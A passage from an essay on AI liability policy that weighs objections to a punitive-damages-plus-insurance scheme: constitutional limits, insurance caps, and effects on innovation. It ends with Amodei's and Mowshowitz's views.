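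One objection is that the scheme depends on smaller accidents coming first. If the first serious failure is the catastrophe, no court will have imposed the extra damages before it happens. Insurers could still charge for the danger in advance, but they would have little experience to base a price on. They would also need to observe how careful each developer is, or compulsory insurance could backfire in the way Shavell describes. Evaluators inside AI companies might supply some of that information.

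The damages would also face constitutional challenges. In 2003, the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If the smaller accident caused $50 million in losses, a $10 billion award would be 200 times the compensation. To uphold it, courts would have to accept that the extra damages serve a different purpose from ordinary punishment.

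Insurers may not be able to provide enough cover either. US nuclear operators must buy private insurance and, after a serious accident, contribute to a shared pool, but Congress capped their total liability. An AI insurance scheme could easily end up with a similar cap, which would bring back the problem Weil wants to solve.

Critics also worry that strict liability would discourage useful products, because developers would pay for the harm their models cause but receive only part of the benefit. This is a real drawback, though governments could subsidise especially valuable uses instead of making accident victims bear the loss.

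Amodei favours a negligence standard, which doesn't go as far as Weil's position. But he says that complying with safety regulation should not protect a company from being sued, which conflicts with the Illinois bill that OpenAI supported. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is vital but not enough on its own, because "the incentives do not line up".
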